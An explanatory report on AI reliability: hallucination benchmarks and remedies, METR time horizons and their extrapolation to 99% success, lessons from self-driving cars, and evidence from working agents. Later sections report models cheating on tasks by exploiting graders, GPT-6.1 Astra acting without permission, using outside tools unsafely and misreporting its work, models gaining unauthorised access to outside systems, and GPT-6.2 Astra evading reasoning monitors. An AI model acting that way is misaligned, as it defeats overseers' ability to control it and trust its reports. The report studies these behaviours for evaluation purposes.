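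The researchers also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. When the questions stated no penalty, this cut the rate of wrong answers from 28–47% to 9–20%. It also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

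Some testers already use penalties. Jackson and colleagues cite the 2025 preprint as a reason for theirs, and Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score with a penalty of 1. But the experiments tested instructions and a safeguard, and none trained a model with the new scoring. The Omniscience Index has risen, but that doesn't show that penalties work either, since much of the rise came from higher accuracy.

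Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model that declines to answer at the right times when a test states the penalty for errors may still answer or decline at the wrong times in an ordinary conversation, where the stakes are unstated. Their emphasis on public benchmarks can also make developers seem more constrained than they are. A company can penalise false answers in its own training whatever the leaderboards reward, and OpenAI did release GPT-5-mini, which often declines to answer. The paper discloses that three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

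### What the available remedies achieve

The AAAI report lists several ways to reduce false statements, including *retrieval*, in which a system finds relevant documents and bases its answer on them. The report warns that the system may retrieve errors or even satire. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that using a good source correctly is harder than finding one. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT's. This was partly because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found.

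*Fact-checking tools*, such as calculators and citation indexes, work well when a claim is something they can compute or look up. For example, a citation index can confirm that a paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it.

*Rule-based checks* reject answers that break written rules. If a company has written its refund policy as formal rules, a program can block an answer that promises a refund the policy forbids. Amazon Web Services previewed such a product in December 2024. Most factual questions have no such rules, so the method suits narrow tasks better than general knowledge.

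Reasoning step by step helps some models. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% with a little reasoning, then rose to 33.5% at medium effort and fell to 25.7% at high effort. Longer reasoning tends to produce more detailed answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one, with an average hallucination rate of 76.8% compared with 75.8% for the ordinary model.

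*Further training* is the main approach in use, according to AAAI, and includes training on specialist documents and on people's ratings of answers. But Fan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on unfamiliar material made models less factual, and others in which reinforcement learning made them less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

Telling a model to decline when evidence is missing can be surprisingly effective. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this instruction alone and with a separate filter. The instruction alone reduced hallucinations to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, though both then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the filter lowered the hallucination rate from 6% to 4%, a difference of one answer in a test of 50 questions. With so few questions, even a result of zero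 is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

A model that often declines to answer makes fewer false statements, but a person has to find the answers it does not give. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each answered 38.8% of questions adequately. Llama declined more often and hallucinated on 30% of questions, compared with 59% for Gemma. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

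## How long a task models can finish at 50, 80 and 99 percent

Short factual questions are a poor test of how well a model can do a day's work. The usual measure of performance on longer tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a chosen success rate. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success. Employers often need 99% or more, but nobody has measured a horizon at that level, so any figure for it is an extrapolation.

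### How METR measures a horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

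The people timed on these tasks get the same instructions as the model and know nothing else about the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new results, therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

METR then runs the model six times on each task. A program grades the results, and human reviewers check any run that looks like cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

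success rate = 1/(1 + (t/T)ᵇ)

If T is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve of success rate against task length, the 80% horizon is T divided by 4^(1/b). That is a quarter of the 50% horizon when b is 1 and a sixteenth when b is 0.5, so two models with the same 50% horizon can have very different 80% horizons.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can finish. People often take it to be the time a model can work on its own, but one of the original METR paper's main authors rejected that reading in a METR note of January 2026. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

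A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on each of them. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore behaved like the agent that fails the same tasks every time on about two thirds of these tasks, and like the agent that fails at random on the other third.

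### The same models at 50% and 80%

The table gives both horizons for five models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong that copies them from METR. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR tested the first four models on its original 170 tasks and Claude Mythos Preview on a newer suite of 228.

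| Model | METR's result published | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5.2 |

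Ord's constant failure rate model predicts a ratio of 3.1, and every model in the table has a higher one.

With the newer suite, METR calculated in January 2026 that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, close to its original estimate of seven months, and every 89 days since 2024. According to METR's tracker, the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. The table's longest comparison between recent models is consistent with this. In the 13 months between o3 and Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew about ninefold and the 50% horizon at least tenfold, so both doubled about every four months.

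Over shorter periods, the 50% and 80% horizons can grow at different rates. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon rose by only seven minutes.

METR has also revised some of these numbers. The current version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives o3 a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation (the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves), which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

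### Extending the curve to 99%

Claude Opus 4.5 is a useful example because METR measured its 50% and 80% horizons on the same suite, and neither is above 16 hours. The simplest way to estimate its 99% horizon is to use Ord's constant failure rate model, which puts it at 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or about four minutes. But the same model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, while METR measured 27 minutes.

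A logistic curve can fit both measurements. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, so the curve's slope is b = ln(4)/ln(10.7), or about 0.58. Success at 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 99^(1/b), which is about 2,600. The 50% horizon is four hours and 49 minutes, so the 99% horizon is about seven seconds.

The next table adds two variants and shows how long the 99% horizon would take to reach 4 hours and 49 minutes if it doubled every four months.

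| Method | 99% horizon | Doublings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate, from the 50% horizon | 4 minutes | 6.1 | 2.0 years |
| Constant failure rate, from the 80% horizon | 73 seconds | 7.9 | 2.6 years |
| Logistic curve through both horizons | 7 seconds | 11.3 | 3.8 years |
| Weibull curve through both horizons | 2.5 seconds | 12.8 | 4.3 years |

If we count from December 2025, a model could do nearly five hours of this kind of work with 99% reliability around the end of 2027 by the first method, or in the autumn of 2029 by the logistic curve. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the wait would lengthen to about three and a half years by the first method and six and a half years by the logistic curve.

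These figures are extrapolated beyond the data. METR says on its tracker that it publishes no 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. A few faulty tasks could also dominate the result. If one task in 100 is impossible as written, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%. METR still expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because those at 50% and 80% do.

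A small error in the steepness of the curve also becomes a very large error at 99%. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 16 hours and its 80% horizon is 3 hours and 6 minutes, the logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, about 37 times that of Opus 4.5. If its 50% horizon is really 32 hours, which is consistent with METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours", and its 80% horizon stays the same, the curve is flatter and the 99% horizon falls to about 50 seconds. The method causes this drop, since doing better on long tasks doesn't make a model worse at short ones.

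There is also evidence that a single smooth curve is the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for the models hardly changed with length between about two and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily outside that range. An agent that gets 90% of half-hour tasks right might therefore do little better on five-minute ones. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is also much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The calculation for Opus 4.5 starts at the edge of this flat range and assumes a constant slope across it.

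Models seem to do better on short tasks than the logistic curve predicts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the models available in March 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people less than four minutes. The curve for Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, predicts a success rate of only 92% on a four-minute task. This suggests that a 99% horizon of seven seconds is too pessimistic, but it doesn't establish one of several minutes, because "almost every time" could still mean 97%.

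### Where the suite runs out of long tasks

To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. Of the 228 tasks in the newer suite, 31 take people eight hours or longer, and only five take 16 hours or longer. METR had timed people on only five of the 31, so it estimated the lengths of the rest. Weeks after releasing the suite, METR described it as nearly saturated in its progress report for February 2026. Since May, METR has warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

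The shortage leads to wide margins of error. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Given that interval, the model's horizon could be barely longer than Opus 4.5's or more than ten times as long, so a single result like this can't show whether progress has accelerated.

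The lack of very long tasks affects the 80% horizon less, because the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than Mythos Preview's three-hour horizon. But METR fits a single curve to all the tasks, so mistakes about the longest ones can still shift the 80% estimate.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite and found more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in the grading. METR disclosed that its post on the results needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

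METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways, which R&D World lists with the confidence interval for one of them.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is nearly seven full-time working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. How METR treats the cheating runs matters so much because the suite has few long tasks. If Sol appears to succeed on most of them, the curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task. If METR leaves the cheating runs out, it loses its data on several of these tasks, and the interval becomes extremely wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

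The usual rule makes sense for a user who cares about reliability. A programmer who makes a test pass by tampering with it hasn't fixed the program, and an employer would have to discover the tampering and redo the work. Sol's three results also show a general limit of automatic grading, since a grader that fails to detect cheating records it as a success.

METR has since relied more on other tests. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. Its newest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*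 (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they scored useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Does reliability follow after a lag?

One reading of the horizons is that models become able to do a task first and reliable at it later. In August 2025, GPT-5 could complete tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time. Nine months later, Mythos Preview could complete longer tasks 80% of the time. The paper that introduced the horizon attributes its growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. On this reading, 99% reliability is some years behind 50%, and people disagree only about how many.

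Gary Marcus takes the opposite view in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written in May 2026, when the Mythos Preview result caused alarm on social media. He calls 50% a low and arbitrary bar. He disputes some commentators' claim that the model had "broken" METR's graph because it could do almost everything in the suite. That was true only at 50%, he says, and the same tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% and still more at 95%. Since METR has no data at 95% or 99%, he argues, nobody knows whether the curves at those levels will keep rising. He also suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools around the models, such as code interpreters and verification, and might not carry over to work outside programming.

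Marcus is right about the missing data, but he overstates his case when he claims that a graph at 50% does not address reliable performance at all. A model can raise its success rate on eight-hour tasks by failing less often on work it could already sometimes do, and METR also publishes results at 80%. A 50% success rate is not obviously low for someone new to a project, since the people in METR's original data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half.

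His doubt about transfer to other work has more support. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises the timings because they come from a small and biased sample of people. He also points out, as METR's own paper does, that very few of the tasks punish a single mistake. An agent that breaks a program can usually edit it and try again, but one that sends a payment to the wrong account may not get a second attempt. For such work, even an accurate 80% horizon could overstate the length of task that agents can finish at that rate.

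A better test of the two readings would be to run successive generations of models on a large set of short, carefully checked tasks. If the lag is real, failure rates on ten-minute tasks should keep falling from 10% to 1% and below. They may instead level off, even as the 50% horizon grows, if Marcus's doubts are justified.

### Tasks from inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at the companies' own research work. In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated from OpenAI's first figures that its agents had an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes. In November, Naam used newer data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to estimate a horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward because some failures may be due to ambiguous requests, impossible tasks or broken tools.

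Naam compares these with the METR-style horizons that people infer for the newest models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's times describe its own specialists, 16 minutes of their work could equal as much as 2 hours and 40 minutes on METR's scale, which would reduce OpenAI's gap from 33-fold to threefold. The 16-minute figure would still matter to employers, because their staff are usually specialists in their own work.

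Naam also claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. Two sets of success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) allow a rough check. The horizons below come from a logistic curve through the two rates for each month, with 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes as the midpoints of the ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
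|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon rose by about a quarter. This favours Naam's view, and we would also expect it if the 50% bar overstates what models can do. But each curve has only two points, both from tasks far longer than 16 minutes, so the 80% estimates have the same weakness as the 99% estimate for Opus 4.5. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as they improve, which would hold down the success rate even if reliability on any fixed task was rising.

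Agents' success at OpenAI depended on the kind of work as well as its length. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The 44-point gap between monitoring and launching was four times the 11-point gap in October between two-to-four-hour tasks and four-to-eight-hour tasks.

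## What self-driving cars and working AI agents show

Benchmarks can only approximate what happens when people rely on a machine every day. Self-driving cars have the longest record of such use. Engineers have worked on them for about forty years, and passengers in several American cities can now pay for a ride in a car with no driver. AI agents in offices have a much shorter record, and most of it comes from the companies that build or use them.

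### The march of nines

Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described it to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, and each further nine takes as much work as the one before. He thought his team got through two or three nines in about five years, with more to go.

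Each nine takes equal work but removes 90% of the remaining failures. If Karpathy remembers correctly, self-driving gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months, which means the failure rate halved every six to nine months. METR's older trend for AI agents, a doubling of the time horizon every seven months, falls within that range. On these figures, driving took a long time because it needed so many nines, not because it improved unusually slowly.

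It would also be surprising for the work per nine to stay constant, because failures get harder to find as they become rarer. If a fault affects one drive in 100, engineers will see it about ten times in 1,000 drives. If it affects one drive in 10,000, they need 100,000 drives to see it as often. A company can keep up only if it collects far more data at each stage, as Tesla could from its customers' cars. AI companies also have many users, but errors such as a wrong clause in a contract are harder to recognise than a crash.

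Karpathy gave the number of nines from memory and didn't say which failures he was counting. His rule is an experienced engineer's summary, and nobody has tested whether progress follows it.

### From a perfect ride to a paid service

In 1986, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads. In 1995, another of the university's vehicles steered itself for 98.2% of a 2,849-mile trip across the United States, or nearly two nines (99%), while researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. A person had to steer for the other 52 miles.

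Karpathy first rode in a self-driving car in 2013, when a friend at Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, took him around Palo Alto for about half an hour. He described the drive as perfect, with "zero intervention" (Electrek, 2025). He told Patel that he had thought the technology was very close and is now "very unimpressed by demos".

Simple arithmetic supports his caution. A car that needs help at random moments, on average once every 43 minutes, will complete half of its half-hour drives without help. At 25 miles an hour, it needs help once every 18 miles on average. Patel put the human rate at one mistake every 400,000 miles, which is about 22,000 times as far, a gap of a little over four nines. At the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla, closing four nines of it would take between seven and eleven years.

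Waymo's progress roughly matched that, although an intervention is much milder than a crash. In 2018 it began charging for rides in the Phoenix area, mostly with an employee at the wheel. In 2020, seven years after Karpathy's ride, it opened a driverless service to the public there, and in 2024 it removed the waiting list in San Francisco. By the spring of 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

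Karpathy doesn't accept that this completes the task. He would count self-driving as finished only when people no longer need a driving licence. In October 2025 he said that Waymo had few cars and ran them at a loss, so by his standard the work is still unfinished after almost forty years.

### Waymo's crashes compared with those of human drivers

Waymo's crash record is much better than that of human drivers in the same places. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

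The researchers work for Waymo, but US companies must report such crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check the counts. Crashes with serious injuries are rare, so the margin of error is wide, from 39% to 99% fewer crashes. The comparison group also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the results don't show that Waymo is 85% safer than a careful driver. An 85% reduction in failures is also slightly less than one added nine of reliability, which is a 90% reduction.

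Deaths are too rare for a study of this size. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The American rate was 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is no higher than f takes about 3/f trials without a failure, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

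| What the fleet has to show about deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million |
| Its actual rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion |
| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion |

Waymo's study covers about a fifth of the smallest requirement, 275 million miles, which assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. People also have to agree on which deaths count. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. A count of every fatal crash involving a Waymo would include this one, but few people would blame the Waymo.

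Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety before cars went on sale. Waymo avoided this problem by starting in a small area and expanding as its record grew. It could also show that its cars were safe much sooner for injuries than for deaths. Human drivers have 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that Waymo's rate was no higher.

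### The people who help the cars

In an unclear situation, a Waymo car can send a question to a person in an operations centre, who might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a way around an obstacle. Waymo says the car remains in control of the driving. Karpathy suspected that people were more involved than passengers might expect, and that companies had moved the driver "to somewhere where you can't see them". He acknowledged that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

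In early 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If every car was on the road, the average car could receive no more than about 84 seconds of help per hour, even if the assistants worked without a pause, so they can't be driving most of these cars most of the time.

The cars still depend on that help in unusual conditions. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars handled many of the junctions on their own but often asked the assistants for confirmation. So many requests arrived together that the assistants fell behind, and cars stopped and blocked traffic. A staff large enough for the usual flow of requests can be too small when a single event makes many cars need help at the same time.

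Stopping to ask also helps make the service safe, because it turns a possible crash into a delay. This works only if the car notices that it is unsure, and agents were poor at this in Rabanser and colleagues' web-research tests.

### Differences between cars and software

Patel raised several objections to Karpathy's comparison. He suggested that self-driving cars took so long partly because a car's mistakes can kill people. A crash can also end a company's permission to operate. California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. By contrast, a bad draft or a failed program can usually be thrown away.

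Karpathy replied that this is true of casual programming but not of software people depend on. A single mistake can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers, and he called the possible harm from software "almost unbounded". Running many copies of an agent also multiplies its mistakes. If an agent made one catastrophic mistake in seven years of work, which is how often Patel said human drivers make a mistake, 100,000 copies working at a human pace would make about 39 a day.

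Patel also argued that self-driving engineers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Putting a model into a new occupation might then be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't convinced. He agreed that newer models generalise better, but said they still make many mistakes and have many gaps. Software also involves far more kinds of work than driving.

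Karpathy did accept that digital work has economic and technical advantages, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". Adding a robotaxi requires another car, while adding a copy of a model requires only computing power. A car has to react within a fraction of a second, so it can't use a huge model or make ten attempts and choose a result by vote, but an agent preparing a report overnight can do both. Engineers can also change code and send it to every user at once.

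Retrying, voting and fast updates make some nines of reliability much quicker to gain for software agents than for self-driving cars. But retrying helps much less when an agent's actions are hard to undo or its mistakes are hard to notice, so the comparison with driving fits those cases best.

Karpathy called his own ten-year timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions, according to Fortune (2025). His critics thought he had relied too heavily on the precedent of self-driving cars. Zvi wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that a decade seemed "like an eternity" for making agents work, because developers could quickly solve many of the problems on Karpathy's list if they put in the effort. He found the estimate less strange as a forecast for full AGI.

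### Research agents that need rescuing

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled person a few days. But according to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. A success rate that counts these tasks overstates how often the agents could have succeeded alone. In October, the agents' success rate on tasks of this length was 35%. If half of those successes also needed help, the unaided rate would have been about 18%.

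An agent that needs help can still save a lot of time. Suppose a task takes a researcher six hours and an agent succeeds 35% of the time. The researcher checks every result and does the failed tasks from scratch. If checking takes half an hour, the researcher spends an average of 4.4 hours per task. If checking takes two hours, the average is 5.9 hours and the saving almost disappears. Every intervention reduces the saving further, so the share of tasks that needed help is hard to interpret without knowing how long the help took.

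In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on complete research projects, using two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work assessed the two resulting papers and rejected both. Another run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

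Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if such agents produced acceptable papers three times out of four, they would fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. The original authors know their questions better than anyone, but they may also judge a different approach harshly. The contrast between the engineering and the finished papers is more informative than the number of failures. A program can check whether code runs, but judging whether an experiment answers the question takes an expert. In METR's latest results, agents also do worse on tasks that need judgment.

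### More code, but less growth in finished software

People use agents most for programming, where the gains shrink between writing code and delivering a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

One explanation is that writing code is only part of the work behind a release. If it accounts for 36% of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while design, review and testing take as long as before, releases will rise by 30%. Checking unreliable code could be part of what limits releases. But developers may also be using AI for small changes that never needed their own release, and users may not want more software. We would expect this gap if unreliability were limiting the benefits of AI, but the gap doesn't establish the cause.

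The Remote Labor Index measures finished work more directly. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models, collected 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

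In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of the 240. Reviewers found poor quality in about 46% of the agents' work, incomplete results in about 36%, and damaged or unusable files in about 18%. These agents are now more than a year old, so the 2.5% is a baseline rather than an estimate of how the models of late 2026 would perform. A score this low is also weak evidence about reliability in the narrow sense, because many of the failures may have occurred because the agents lacked the necessary abilities.

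### Half a million lines in eleven days

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is strong evidence that AI agents can already handle some large jobs. Agents working under one engineer ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days.

That is about 48,700 lines a day. The engineer would have had to read 1.7 lines a second to finish them in an eight-hour day, so he or she could not have reviewed all the code carefully. The project relied on tests instead, and agents could revise faulty code until it passed.

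Porting suits this method especially well because the old program already defines the correct behaviour, so agents can work on many parts at once. Most projects start without such a complete definition. Tests also check only the cases that somebody thought to include, so a program could pass all of them and still contain a security flaw of the kind that worries Karpathy, unnoticed for months.

The Bun port is consistent with the rejection of the two papers. Agents did a large amount of engineering in both cases, but a program could check most of what mattered in the port, while the value of the papers depended on expert judgment.

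### Selected cases and self-reports

A successful port makes news, but companies rarely announce the ones they abandon. Anthropic, which sells coding agents, bought Bun in December 2025, so it has a reason to publicise the result. That doesn't make the line count wrong, but we can't work out a failure rate from one success without knowing how many similar projects failed. Companies must report self-driving car crashes, but no law requires them to report agents' ordinary failures.

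People can also misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers did on their own projects. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The experiment used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer apply. But the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to doubt surveys in which workers estimate how much time AI saves them.

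When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, some programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI may help most on those tasks, so leaving them out could make the tools look less useful than they are. Selection can therefore bias the evidence in either direction.

Models also change faster than researchers can study them. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with newer models within months of the work by Kirgis and colleagues. Waymo updates its software too, but it can pool data from tens of millions of miles because the basic task stays the same. An office agent may get a new model, new tools and new kinds of work in the same year. By the time a company has seen enough failures to estimate a failure rate, it may no longer be using that agent.

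### The release that OpenAI withdrew

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model was unreliable. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* article, the model was better than its predecessors at completing demanding tasks from start to finish without human help, but it scored worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of whether it did what people wanted.

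OpenAI's testers found two main faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. The model sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. It also did not always report accurately what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

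Both faults make an agent less reliable even when it completes its task. An agent asked to tidy a customer database might also change who has access to it. Even if the agent does the tidying perfectly, its owner can no longer predict or limit what it will do. If the agent's report leaves out the change, the owner has no reason to look for it.

Jain described a trade-off with what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on this. But an agent that works hard to get past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. Training that raises the success rate on long tasks can therefore make the remaining failures worse.

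The trade-off doesn't seem to be fixed. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, was both more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra's behaviour led to about half as many serious warnings as Sol's. This kind of reliability then got worse in GPT-6.1. OpenAI did not publish failure rates for 6.1 with its decision, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was or how close the model came to OpenAI's standard.

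OpenAI had other reasons for caution at the time of the withdrawal. Several companies had disclosed that their models had gained access to outside systems without permission during testing. OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable models, then resumed after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

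OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the news of the withdrawal. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as a model for users' "hardest projects". A problem serious enough to stop a release delayed the next version by weeks, whereas each added nine of reliability at Tesla took about two years. But OpenAI may not have fully solved the problem. The system card, as quoted by Zvi, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. However, the new model is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1.

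The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test. If so, OpenAI's test results would understate how often the model exceeds its permissions in use, and only records of its real work could show the difference.

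## Surveys that ask whether reliability will improve soon

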